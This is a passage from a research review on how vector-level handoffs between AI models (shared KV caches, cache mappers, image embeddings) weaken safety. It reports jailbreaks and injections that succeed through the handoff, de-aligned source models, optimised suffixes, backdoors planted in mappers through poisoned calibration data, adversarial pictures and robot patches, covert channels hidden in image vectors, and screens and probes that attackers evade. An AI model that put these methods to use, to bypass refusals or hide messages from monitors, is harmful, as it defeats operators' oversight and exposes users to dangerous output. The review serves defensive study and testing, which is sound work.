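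Every mapper lowered the target's accuracy, but the data do not suggest that this caused the increases in harmful answers. Mappers that lowered accuracy more on GSM8K did not raise the rate of harmful answers more, and the correlation between the two effects was −0.40.

An earlier study by Lin and colleagues, described in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), found that reusing a cache can change a model's safety even without a mapper or an attacker. They took a cache computed by a base model and used it in the version of the same model trained to follow instructions. Most of the models they tested became more harmful. The reused values mattered more than the reused keys, whereas the keys mattered more in Wang and colleagues' attacks on accuracy. Lin and colleagues proposed a repair, VReparo, but did not test attacks or mappers between different models.

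Refusals can weaken even when a model uses a compressed copy of its own cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou stored the caches of eleven models with fewer bits per number. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. No level of compression was safe for all models. Compression can also help a defender. In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues found that it made some optimised and encoded jailbreaks fail by discarding the malicious content. Together with the Llama results, these findings suggest that refusals depend on details of the cache that ordinary quality measures barely detect, and that disturbing those details can make a model more or less safe.

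### Jailbreak templates and repeated switching

A more determined user can wrap the request in a published jailbreak template, such as a role-play scenario, which requires no knowledge of the models or the mapper. Baser and colleagues tried ten families of templates in each of the 24 settings and compared each result with the same template's success on the target alone. Of these 240 comparisons, 93 showed a significant increase, and 79 remained significant after correcting for testing ten templates at once. With the ridge mapper fitted on web text, role-play succeeded against Qwen 54.7% of the time, up from 26.4%. In three settings, no template showed a significant increase.

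Some attackers can also make a system switch models. Coding assistants let users switch with a command, and other systems choose a model for each request automatically. To imitate this switching, the study mapped the cache of a plain harmful request back and forth between the two models up to six times before one of them answered.

Switching significantly raised the rate of harmful answers in 16 of the 24 settings, including all eight on Ministral. With the ridge mapper fitted on chat, Qwen's rate rose from 20.0–22.5% to 36–39% over two to five switches, while its MMLU score stayed between 66% and 74%. But switching did not raise the rate for Qwen or Llama when the ridge mapper, its neural variant or CacheBridge was fitted on web text. With the ridge mapper, repeated conversion damaged the models' abilities before it weakened their refusals.

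Neither model wrote anything between switches in these tests, so they don't show what happens in a real conversation. Models usually switch between turns, and each computes its own cache for the text it writes. Computing its own cache might restore some of the target's normal behaviour, or the growing history of mapped text might make the problem worse. Baser and colleagues leave this to future work.

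### A source model without refusals

Some people publish "de-aligned" copies of open-weight models, with the refusals removed. Such a copy has the same architecture as the original, so it works with the original's mapper. An operator might download one by mistake, or prefill might run on a server or agent that someone else controls. Baser and colleagues replaced the source with a public de-aligned copy, left the mapper and target unchanged, and sent plain harmful requests.

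This was the only attack that succeeded in all 24 settings. It raised the rate of harmful answers by 16.3 to 45.4 points on HarmBench and by 16.0 to 64.9 points on StrongREJECT, where the targets alone complied with at most 2.2% of requests. With the same mapper, the de-aligned source raised the HarmBench rate by 16 to 48 points more than the normal source did.

The target's decisions match the source's only some of the time. One de-aligned version of Qwen3-14B answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B refused on its own. After the handoff, Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them, about two thirds. With a de-aligned version from another publisher, it answered 69 of 145 such requests, just under half.

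A de-aligned model answers more harmful requests on its own than the target does after the handoff, so someone who only wants such answers could run it directly. The result matters more to an operator who relies on the larger target to refuse, and to an attacker who wants the larger model's abilities. An attacker who controls the source could also write arbitrary numbers into the cache, so the published rates are a lower bound on what this access allows.

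The direction of the handoff made little difference. When a larger de-aligned source handed over to a smaller target, harmful answers rose in all 24 settings, by 20.8 to 59.2 points. With a normal source, they still rose significantly in 15 settings.

SwaT also allowed tests on three pairs of models from different families, with two mappers for each pair. Without an attack, harmful answers rose significantly with four of the six mappers. With a role-play template, the success rate for one pair rose from 14.5% to 87.4%. With two mappers fitted on web text, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench did not change significantly, either without an attack or with a de-aligned source. On StrongREJECT, however, the de-aligned source raised the rate significantly with all six mappers. Using models from different families is therefore not a reliable protection.

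### Optimising text through the mapper

The attacks so far needed no computation. With the weights of the source, the mapper and the target, an attacker can also optimise a piece of text for the whole path. Baser and colleagues adapted GCG, the text attack described earlier, to search for a 20-token suffix *s* that minimises

L(*s*) = −log P( *y* | M( S(*x* ∥ *s*) ) )

Here *x* is the harmful request, S gives the source's cache for the request and suffix, M is the mapper, and P is the probability that the target begins with the compliant opening *y*. Ordinary GCG leaves out S and M, so the target reads the text directly. Optimizing through S and M still produces a text suffix, so the attack does not require a system that accepts vectors from users.

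The study used 40 requests that, without a suffix, the target refused whether or not there was a handoff. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 65.0% of them with Qwen, 37.5% with Llama and 42.5% with Ministral. Suffixes optimised through SwaT fitted on chat succeeded on 90.0%, 92.5% and 90.0%, respectively. Finding one suffix typically took 3 to 48 minutes on a single GPU, depending on the models.

Other mappers helped the attacker less. The optimised suffixes did significantly better than ordinary GCG in 11 of the 24 settings and significantly worse in none. On Qwen, the rate changed by at most 7.5 points in either direction with every mapper except SwaT. Each request accounts for 2.5 points, so small differences mean little. The attacker also needs the mapper's weights, which an operator may be able to keep private.

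All these jailbreaks arrive as text, so a filter can still inspect them before the source reads them. But filtering doesn't show whether the target will refuse after the handoff. An operator who lets some harmful requests through because the target normally refuses them would be relying on refusals that the handoff may have weakened.

### Prompt injection through a subagent

Baser and colleagues tested the situation in the coding example with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B hardened against prompt injection. Its prompt format has a separate section for untrusted data, and its developers trained it to ignore instructions there. The subagent was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which did not have this training.

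The first benchmark used 208 tasks with data from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for language models. In each task, the researchers planted an order to print "Hacked!", using eight variants that differed in wording, position and fake formatting. The second benchmark used a sample of 3,000 items from TaskTracker, each of which asks a question about a paragraph containing a second, planted task, such as a request for code or a harmful question.

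| How Meta-SecAlign-8B received the prompt | AlpacaFarm injections followed | TaskTracker injections followed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read it itself | 0.4% | 2.1% | 63.8% | 87.2% |
| Cache from the 3B subagent, four mappers fitted on web text | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% | 48.8–53.2% | 62.0–78.4% |
| Cache from the 3B subagent, SwaT fitted on chat | 44.2% | 17.6% | 55.0% | 80.8% |
| Cache from the unhardened Llama-3.1-8B, no mapper | 31.9% | 19.7% | 65.0% | 85.2% |

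The attacker only had to write the planted text. On AlpacaFarm, the target model went from following almost no injections to following more than a quarter of them with each mapper fitted on web text. With the worst mapper, it followed 44.2%. The 3B subagent followed 42.7% on its own.

With the neural-network mapper fitted on chat, the target followed only 1.9% of the AlpacaFarm injections, but this makes the mapper look safer than it is. For one type of attack, the target refused between 46% and 69% of the prompts instead of ignoring the injection and completing the user's task. On TaskTracker, the target followed 20.1% of the injections with the same mapper, the highest rate of all.

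Printing "Hacked!" is harmless, and the tests used single prompts. An agent with tools might have other safeguards, such as asking the user before it runs a command. The results show that the handoff removes most of the model's learned resistance, but not how often a working coding assistant would do damage.

### Testing without a mapper

The last row of the table is a control without the mapper. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a hardened, fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so it can use that model's cache directly. Baser and colleagues had the unhardened model read each prompt and the hardened one answer from the cache. The hardened model followed 31.9% of the AlpacaFarm injections, only 2.8 percentage points fewer than the unhardened model did when it both read and answered.

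Conversion errors can't explain this result, because there was no conversion. A general loss of ability can't explain it either, because the hardened model's accuracy hardly changed. The model's defence seems to depend mostly on how it computes the keys and values for untrusted text. If it doesn't read that text itself, its hardened weights provide little protection while it writes the answer.

Mappers can make matters worse even when the target model has no special defence to lose. With the unhardened Llama-3.1-8B as the target, six of the eight mappers raised its AlpacaFarm rate, by up to 19.3 points. Most of them lowered its rate on TaskTracker.

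The mappers in these tests had learned to predict the unhardened model's cache. One fitted to the hardened model, with calibration text that includes the section for untrusted data, might preserve more of the defence. Baser and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, given the result without a mapper. But that control leaves the unhardened model's cache unchanged, whereas a refitted mapper would learn to make it more like the hardened model's, so only a direct test can settle the question.

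Loos and Eberle provide independent evidence that some trained behaviour is stored in the cache. They fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on twelve tasks, then swapped caches between each original model and its fine-tuned copy. Some tasks taught a way of responding, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, and others taught a skill, such as extracting records from text into a fixed format.

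When an original model answered from the cache of the copy trained to refuse, it largely refused too. When that copy answered from the original's cache, its refusals mostly disappeared. Skills, however, generally depended on the model giving the answer. The original model didn't gain the record-extraction skill from the cache of a copy that had it, and that copy usually kept the skill when it answered from the original's cache of the prompt. This fits CHASM's results, where a target could lose much of its resistance while keeping most of its ability to answer questions.

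The study also found that a few positions had most of the influence, especially tokens from the chat format rather than the user's message. Some behaviours depended substantially on which model supplied the keys and values for the last token of the prompt. In CHASM, the target computes these itself, which may preserve a little of its normal behaviour.

Stronger training can make a behaviour less dependent on the cache. One of Loos and Eberle's models, trained at a learning rate ten times higher, still refused 100% of the time when it used the original model's cache. Developers might therefore be able to train defences that keep working after a handoff better than Meta-SecAlign's did. But these experiments taught models to refuse harmless requests, which is a much narrower behaviour than ordinary safety training teaches.

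### Why capability tests miss the change

Developers mostly judge mappers by accuracy and speed, and even the attention measure that Heo and colleagues recommend is meant to predict accuracy. Studies of direct cache reuse tend to have the same focus. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026), an updated DeepSeek model scored 97.92% on a retrieval test over 32,000 tokens, whether it used its own cache or its predecessor's, but the test didn't measure refusals. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for cache reuse, acknowledges that a reader can't easily verify a cache written by someone else, but leaves security to future work.

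The control without a mapper shows most clearly why capability tests are not enough to approve a handoff. When Meta-SecAlign-8B used the unhardened model's cache instead of its own, it scored slightly higher on MMLU and lost only two points on GSM8K, but the share of injections it followed rose from 0.4% to 31.9%.

Capability tests are also poor at revealing that someone has replaced the source. With a normal source and the ridge mapper fitted on web text, Qwen3-32B scored 71.2% on MMLU and 79.2% on GSM8K. With a de-aligned source, Baser and colleagues measured 69.4% and 76.8%. Both sets of scores are well below the target's own 79.2% and 92.0%, but an operator who had already accepted the loss from the mapper would hardly notice the further drop.

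The measured loss of capability also depends on the test. When Baser and colleagues passed harmless requests back and forth between models, GSM8K accuracy had fallen significantly in all 24 chains by the third handoff. With Qwen and CacheBridge, it dropped from about 91% to 8.0%, while MMLU stayed at 71.2%. MMLU scores a single token, so a model can do well on it even after losing the ability to work through a problem. Heo and colleagues had reported that their mapper remained stable across multi-turn handoffs, but the CHASM chains may be a harsher test because they repeatedly convert an already converted cache.

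To detect these failures, an operator has to test refusals and resistance to injection through the handoff itself, using the deployed source, mapper and target. It would help to test longer answers, and also to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The operator would also need to repeat the tests after an update to any of the three components, since the results differed so much between pairs.

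### The calibration text

The text used to fit a mapper affects how much safety the target loses. Baser and colleagues compared web text with chat conversations for 12 combinations of model pair and mapper type. Chat led to a greater loss of safety from jailbreak templates and from switching in 10 of the 12, and to a greater loss without an attack in 8. There was no clear pattern for de-aligned sources or optimised suffixes.

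Some of the mappers fitted on chat also drew on more layers of the source model, so the researchers checked whether the extra capacity explained the improvement. On Qwen, with eight source layers per target layer, fitting on chat instead of web text raised the success rate of role-play from 49.7% to 74.8%. Doubling the source layers while keeping the web text raised it only to 54.1%, so the change of text accounted for most of the improvement in this comparison.

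Chat text is a natural choice for an operator who runs a chatbot, and it often gave better accuracy. With Llama and SwaT, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.8% with web text to 74.8% with chat text. But the same choice can make jailbreaks through the handoff easier, and an operator who compares only accuracy wouldn't see this.

### Backdoored mappers

An attacker who can contribute calibration data can plant a backdoor in the mapper. The ridge mapper is a convenient target because its formula uses the calibration data only through XᵀX and XᵀY, which are sums over all the tokens. The attacker can add to these sums without knowing what other data the operator used.

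In Baser and colleagues' version, some of the added examples pair harmful requests that contain a trigger with caches from a de-aligned copy of the target. From these, the mapper learns to produce a compliant model's cache when a harmful request contains the trigger. Other examples use the normal target's caches for harmful requests without the trigger and for harmless requests with it, so that the mapper behaves normally in these cases.

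With the ridge mapper on Qwen, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers to between 38.3% and 49.2%, depending on how much weight the attacker gave the added data. With a clean mapper, prompts containing the same trigger produced harmful answers 20.8% of the time. The attack did not lower MMLU or GSM8K scores, and it made the regression's fit only slightly worse.

Without the trigger, the backdoored mapper was safer than the clean one, with harmful answers to 13.3% to 13.8% of requests, compared with 22.1%. An operator who compared the two mappers on both refusals and accuracy would probably choose the backdoored one. Unlike the earlier failures, this one can go undetected even in a careful safety test run through the actual handoff, unless the tester happens to try the trigger.

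The backdoor worked with the ridge mapper and its neural-network variant in all three families, with prompts containing the trigger succeeding 46.7% to 77.1% of the time. With five of the six SwaT mappers listed in the study, they succeeded 72.9% to 96.2% of the time. CacheBridge was the most resistant because each of its regressions uses few inputs and can't fit the added data without changing the normal results. On Llama and in one Ministral setting, poisoning CacheBridge lowered GSM8K scores by at least 24 points, which an ordinary capability test would reveal.

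Such an attacker needs to influence how the mapper is fitted. An operator who fits a mapper on its own text, with its own copies of both models, gives outsiders little opportunity to do this. The risk is greater for someone who downloads a finished mapper or uses calibration data or precomputed sums from others. Commercial services already fit mappers on customers' data and let customers download the result, so a mapper could pass between several parties before anyone uses it.

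## Images and sensor signals that reach a model as vectors

Many commercial models already accept vectors that don't come from text, because this is how they process pictures. Researchers call a model that takes both pictures and text a vision-language model. A person can look at the picture but can't read the vectors the language model receives.

### From pixels to vectors

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder, which is a separate neural network, divides the picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. A projector converts these vectors into the form of the language model's embeddings. The language model then reads them in one sequence with the embeddings of the text:

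input = [ *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ ], where [ *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ ] = P( E( picture ) )

Here E is the encoder, P is the projector, each *p* stands for a patch and each *w* for a text token. The encoder CLIP ViT-B/16, for example, divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 patches. Audio and other sensor signals can enter a model the same way, through their own encoders.

Many developers build on a ready-made encoder, often a version of OpenAI's CLIP. An attacker can download the encoder even if the language model is secret. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) altered pictures using only the encoder, and several models that shared it gave wrong answers to different questions about the pictures.

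An attacker who has to supply a picture can't choose the vectors freely, but still has a huge number of pictures to choose from. Researchers often let each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that the picture looks almost the same. This leaves up to 33 choices for each of the 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker can use gradients to search through these choices, much as they could if they were choosing the vectors directly.

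### Harmless-looking pictures with harmful vectors

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, used access to the encoder for jailbreaks. They split a harmful request into a vague question, such as how to make the things in the picture, and a picture that supplied the dangerous subject. An actual picture of a weapon would be easy to spot. They therefore took a harmless picture and adjusted its pixels to minimise

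‖ E( altered picture ) − E( harmful picture ) ‖

When this distance is close to zero, the language model receives almost the same vectors from both pictures, although the altered one looks nothing like the harmful one. The search took 10 to 15 minutes on a single modest GPU. The search doesn't use the question, so one altered picture works with many questions.

Shayegani and colleagues also tried to match the vector that CLIP's text encoder gives for a harmful phrase. On the two open models they attacked, this worked much less well than matching the vector for a picture of the object or of the written words. CLIP's training is meant to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, but the language models evidently responded differently to them.

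### Wrong descriptions from current models

Outsiders usually don't know which encoder a closed model uses, but they can optimise a picture against several public encoders at once and hope it also works on the closed model. Recent studies show that this often succeeds when the goal is to make the model describe the picture wrongly.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues paired 1,000 pictures with 1,000 unrelated target pictures. They altered each picture so that five public encoders produced similar vectors for it and its target, then asked commercial models to describe the altered picture. An attack counted as successful if another AI model rated the similarity between this description and the description of the target at 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Random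 Starts* (2026), Shahgir, Khan and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, with different pictures and a different judge.

| Model | Tested by | Described as the target picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Jia and colleagues | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Jia and colleagues | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jia and colleagues | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | 81.2% |
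| GPT-6.1 Sol | Shahgir and colleagues | 36.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Shahgir and colleagues | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Shahgir and colleagues | 72.1% |

Two older attacks scored below 1% on six commercial models under Jia and colleagues' measure, so chance matches between unrelated pictures must be rare. The two studies used different pictures and attacks as well as different models, so the differences in their results don't show that newer models are more robust. Shahgir and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it low, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length about a picture.

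The attack's success depends heavily on how much the picture may change. In a version that used three encoders, halving the limit from 16 to 8 levels cut the average success rate on six open models from 69.0% to 25.4%. Shahgir and colleagues also trained a small network that produces the alteration directly, without a new search for each picture. On its own, the network succeeded 53.4% of the time on the open models and used about 150 times less computation than one of the established attacks. The same technique has defensive uses, such as making it harder for software to solve CAPTCHAs or recognise people's faces.

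Attacks with altered pictures have also succeeded against ordinary chat products. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, used through their normal websites, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The attacker doesn't need a way to send vectors directly, because the service converts the picture into harmful vectors.

Cleaning a picture before it reaches the model only partly protects against the attack. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression lowered this to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. The best method, a neural network trained to remove an attacker's alterations, lowered it to 58.7%.

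### Jailbreaks that transfer

The evidence is weaker for pictures that make a closed model answer harmful requests. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined more than 40 models and found it very hard to create a picture that jailbroke many of them. Some pictures worked on models closely related to the one used to create them.

Later attacks did somewhat better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimised one picture on a small open model and tried it on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The average success rate was 32.3%, compared with 20.0% without an attack. These tests left out the most harmful requests. The attack also rewords the request, which may explain part of the gain. On open models, the success rate for one set of requests was 40.8% with the text alone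 and 71.8% with the picture added.

In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), pictures optimised on an open model succeeded against GPT-4o an average of 17.0% of the time, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.6% and against Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%. The rates varied greatly between sets of requests, from 11.4% to 58.7% for Gemini. This attack could change each colour value by up to twice as much as the attacks in the table above. All the closed models in the two studies are now small or old, so the results are poor evidence about current flagship models.

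*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests why jailbreaks may transfer less well than attacks that cause wrong descriptions. Attacks on pixels transferred between image classifiers, but attacks on a classifier's internal vectors transferred little or not at all. Different encoders have to recognise the same objects, so a picture that several of them mistake for a dog may well fool another. A jailbreak also depends on how one particular language model reacts to the vectors. If this explanation is right, an attacker who wants to send adversarial vectors directly will usually need a copy of the receiving model.

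### When the harm is visible

In a second kind of attack, a person can find the harmful request by looking at the picture, but the model's safety training doesn't reliably cover requests in that form. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested four such attacks in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*. None of them needs gradients or access to the model's weights.

Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher uses two pictures. One is a legend that assigns a word to each symbol, and the other shows a harmful request written in those symbols. The text prompt asks the model to decode the sentence and carry it out. For comparison, a text cipher replaces the words with invented ones and supplies the legend as text. The researchers tried each request up to five times and also reported the success rate for a single attempt.

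| Model | Text cipher, one attempt | Visual cipher, one attempt | Text cipher, best of five | Visual cipher, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 62.9% | 86.8% | 86.2% |

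Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly more vulnerable to the pictures than to the text cipher. Gemini 3 Flash had an even larger gap with a single attempt, 15.8 points, but it shrank to 8.2 points over five attempts. The other four models showed smaller differences, and for two of them the text cipher worked slightly better over five attempts.

The other three attacks also had mixed results. One replaces a dangerous object in a scene with a harmless one, such as a banana, and asks the model to infer what belongs there. Another does the same with words on book covers or signs, and the last hides each dangerous concept in a picture riddle. The riddles worked less well as pictures than as text on all five models tested with both versions, partly because the models misunderstood the pictures more often. Across all four attacks, the visual version had the higher best-of-five rate in 11 of 23 comparisons.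 Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures. Their data support this for particular models and attacks, but don't show that pictures are generally more dangerous than text.

Some attacks probably failed only because the models couldn't interpret the pictures, so better vision could make these attacks more effective. But the harmful answers are still text, and a small output filter flagged most of the harmful answers to the visual cipher and rarely flagged a refusal. As with a text cipher, testers can also create variants with other symbols and add them to the model's safety training.

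### Robots that act on pictures

Misreading an image can have physical consequences when a model controls a robot. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the carrot", and outputs movements. Two studies tested such models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, looked for pictures that make a robot stop responding. Their attacker has the model's weights and can alter the camera picture, but doesn't know what the user will ask. The attack therefore searches for wordings of the instruction that resist it, then optimises the picture against them. With changes of at most 4 levels out of 255, the three models output their stop signal 76.2% of the time on average (95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0). Random noise produced the signal 8.3% of the time on average for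 OpenVLA and never for the other two. A frozen robot can look as if it has finished its task or is waiting for instructions, which could delay human intervention.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a visible patch of the kind someone could print as a sticker. It covered about 5% of the picture, and designing it required only the encoders' weights. The patch is designed to push the picture's vectors away from their normal values and disturb their relation to the instruction's vectors. The table shows failure rates averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

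| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA with hardened encoder | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

To harden the encoder, Xu and colleagues trained it to give a patched picture nearly the same vectors as the clean one. This cut OpenVLA's failures under the optimised patch by about a third while barely reducing normal performance, but the robot still failed on most tasks. The training helped less against an older attack that uses the whole model's weights. That attack still caused failures 78.3% of the time.

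OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist. The second view may have helped them, though the models differ in other ways. A person might notice a strange patch on a table but could not tell by looking that it would make the robot fail.

Some robots split control between two models. In Dual Process VLA, for example, a large vision-language model handles complex decisions and a smaller module controls the robot's movements in real time. If the first model passes vectors to the second, anyone who can alter those vectors may be able to bypass checks on both the picture and the instruction. The two studies above altered only the camera pictures, so they don't show how well such a link would withstand direct tampering.

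### Using the image input to send other messages

The positions reserved for a picture can also carry a message that has nothing to do with one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, use them to connect different vision-language models without changing the models' weights. The source model first takes a series of latent steps. A trained encoder compresses the resulting hidden states into a message of fixed size, and a linear map converts it into a shared format. A second map and a trained decoder then turn the message into changes Δ to the target's image vectors:

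image vectors = vectors of a fixed dummy picture + *g* · Δ

The number *g*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the message. During training, a model receives short texts in this form, and the encoder and decoder learn to make the model respond as if it had read the text. Each new model needs one encoder, one decoder and two maps, however many models it communicates with.

Liu and colleagues tested four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters in six combinations on nine benchmarks. Their system was 6.0 points more accurate on average than agents that exchanged text, and it ran 1.69 times as fast. With less training data, one combination was still faster than the text agents on every benchmark but less accurate on six of the nine.

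The dummy picture is always the same, and the software adds the message after the encoder has processed the picture. A person or an image filter that inspects the picture therefore learns nothing about the message. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on reasoning and programming benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the target still refuses harmful requests that arrive this way.

Ordinary-looking pictures can also carry hidden messages between agents. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studied agents that share a network for compressing images into vectors. Small changes to these vectors carried information that was hard to detect in the finished picture. The study measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Monitors that saw only the pixels reached 0.61, while those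 that could compare the picture with a reference reached 1.00.

### What a viewable picture adds to testing

Testers can check a model's answer about a picture by looking at the picture. Anyone who sees a panda knows that "dog" is wrong, but nobody can look at a KV cache from an unknown sender and tell what the right answer would be. Operators who process millions of pictures will probably leave this check to a second model, which loses some of the benefit. Many altered pictures also fool models that the attacker never had access to, so they may fool the second model too.

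The receiving system can accept only pictures and compute the vectors itself. A sender is then limited to vectors that its image encoder can produce, and testers can explore the same range by altering pictures. This protection is lost if the system accepts image vectors directly, as the system in *Vision Wormhole* does.

Testers cannot approve a picture just by looking at it, because two nearly identical pictures can lead to very different answers. Comparing the picture pixel by pixel with a trusted original will reveal any changes, but most pictures from strangers come without an original. As well as testing with normal photographs, testers need to optimise altered pictures against the deployed encoder and check how the whole system responds, including its refusals and, for a robot, its movements.

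## Reading and screening a vector message

An operator who has to accept vector messages can try to examine each one before the target model uses it. A statistical screen measures simple properties of the numbers, such as their size. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to recognise one property. Translation tools describe a vector in words. Each method can reveal something, but none yet gives an operator good grounds for accepting a message from an unknown sender.

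### Statistical screens

Brito and Baquero tested a simple screen on their system of specialists and a coordinator. For each specialist, the software measures the size of the keys from its latent steps and compares this with the median for the other specialists on the same question. If the size is more than 1.25 times the median, the software discards that specialist's cache, and the coordinator answers from the remaining ones. The software discards at most one cache per question.

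The table shows the results for 65 HiddenBench questions with one malicious specialist each. Without an attack, the system answered 32.3% of them correctly.

| Change to the specialist's latent-step entries | Malicious caches detected | Exact match without the screen | Exact match with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 65 of 65 | 0% | 33.8% |
| Multiplied by 8 | 65 of 65 | 0% | 38.5% |
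| Random numbers of normal size | 0 of 65 | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Entries from a neighbouring question, normal size | 0 of 65 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Optimised with gradients, normal size | 0 of 65 | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The screen caught the two crude attacks every time and rejected none of the 253 honest caches. It missed all three attacks that kept the entries at a normal size, though only one of them did damage. In that one, the attacker used gradients through the coordinator to make the correct answer less likely. A related screen also caught every crude attack on 7,405 HotPotQA questions. But a port of the damaging attack to 100 HotPotQA questions cut exact match from 47.0% to 16.0% and was never detected.

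The damaging attack needs white-box access and a separate optimisation for each question. When Brito and Baquero reused an alteration optimised for a neighbouring question, exact match fell to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. A single alteration used for all questions did no damage. The screen takes little compute, so it is worth having against accidents and clumsy attackers. But Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after seeing the results, and the rule assumes a single malicious specialist. With two, discarding one cache often leaves the other in place, and discarding two removes about half the evidence.

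More elaborate screens did little better. The best simple statistic caught 35.4% of malicious caches at a threshold that rejects 5% of honest ones. Brito and Baquero also trained a sanitiser, a model that scores the caches for signs of tampering and removes the most suspicious one. It raised exact match from 12.3% to 16.9% against an attack optimised without accounting for the sanitiser. When the attacker also optimised against the sanitiser, the sanitiser removed none of the 65 malicious caches. Exact match was then 9.2%, compared with 10.8% when the same number of caches were removed at random. That is a difference of one question, so the sanitiser did about as well as random removal.

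Any screen that compares senders with each other risks rejecting the most useful message. This kind of screen comes from distributed machine learning, where many computers send updates for one shared model and algorithms discard or outvote the updates that differ most from the rest. It works fairly well there because honest computers are all estimating roughly the same update. Specialists, however, read different evidence, so their caches should differ. If three specialists read routine invoices and a fourth reads the email that reveals a fraud, the fourth will probably send the most unusual cache.

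Rejecting that specialist could make a correct answer wrong. When Brito and Baquero removed one particular specialist in a test without an attack, 10 of the system's 21 correct answers became wrong. The size check avoided this problem in their tests because honest caches had similar sizes whatever the specialists had read. However, it can't detect a harmful change that doesn't alter the size.

### Probes and what the defender has to know

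A probe needs training examples, so its value depends on what the defender already knows about the attack. Parekh measured this dependence on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 200 inputs, for THOUGHTSTEER, the backdoor that an attacker plants in a model's embedding table and activates with a trigger word. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one.

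| What the defender has | Detection method | AUC, best latent step | AUC, last latent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples of the trigger | Distance from the average state | 0.001 | – |
| No examples of the trigger | Clustering (k-means) | 0.086 | – |
| No examples of the trigger | Direction of the output layer | 0.472 | – |
| A clean group and a triggered group | Spectral analysis | 0.999 | 0.963 |
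| A clean group and a triggered group | Sparse autoencoder | 0.993 | 0.317 |
| A clean group and a triggered group | Activation clustering | 0.978 | 0.870 |
| A label for every example | Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the methods with a single AUC, the table shows it in the "best" column.

Parekh describes the distance and k-means results as near chance, which would be an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC of 0.001 means the detector ranked almost every pair backwards, because the triggered states were closer to the average than the clean ones. A defender who flagged the most typical states would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The backdoor's training pulls triggered states into a tight cluster, which may explain the reversal. But without examples of triggered states, a defender doesn't know which end of the ranking to distrust. On the smaller GPT-2 model, activation clustering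 scored 0.555, which is close to chance.

A defender who suspects a certain trigger can run prompts with and without it and compare the two groups of hidden states. All three methods that did this worked well at their best latent step, but the defender has to find that step. The sparse autoencoder method uses a network to rebuild each vector from a few learned components and flags vectors that it rebuilds poorly. At the last step, it did worse than chance. A more thoroughly trained backdoor can also be harder to find. On GPT-2, the AUC of spectral analysis fell from 0.992 to 0.587 when Parekh raised the share of poisoned training examples from 5% to 10%.

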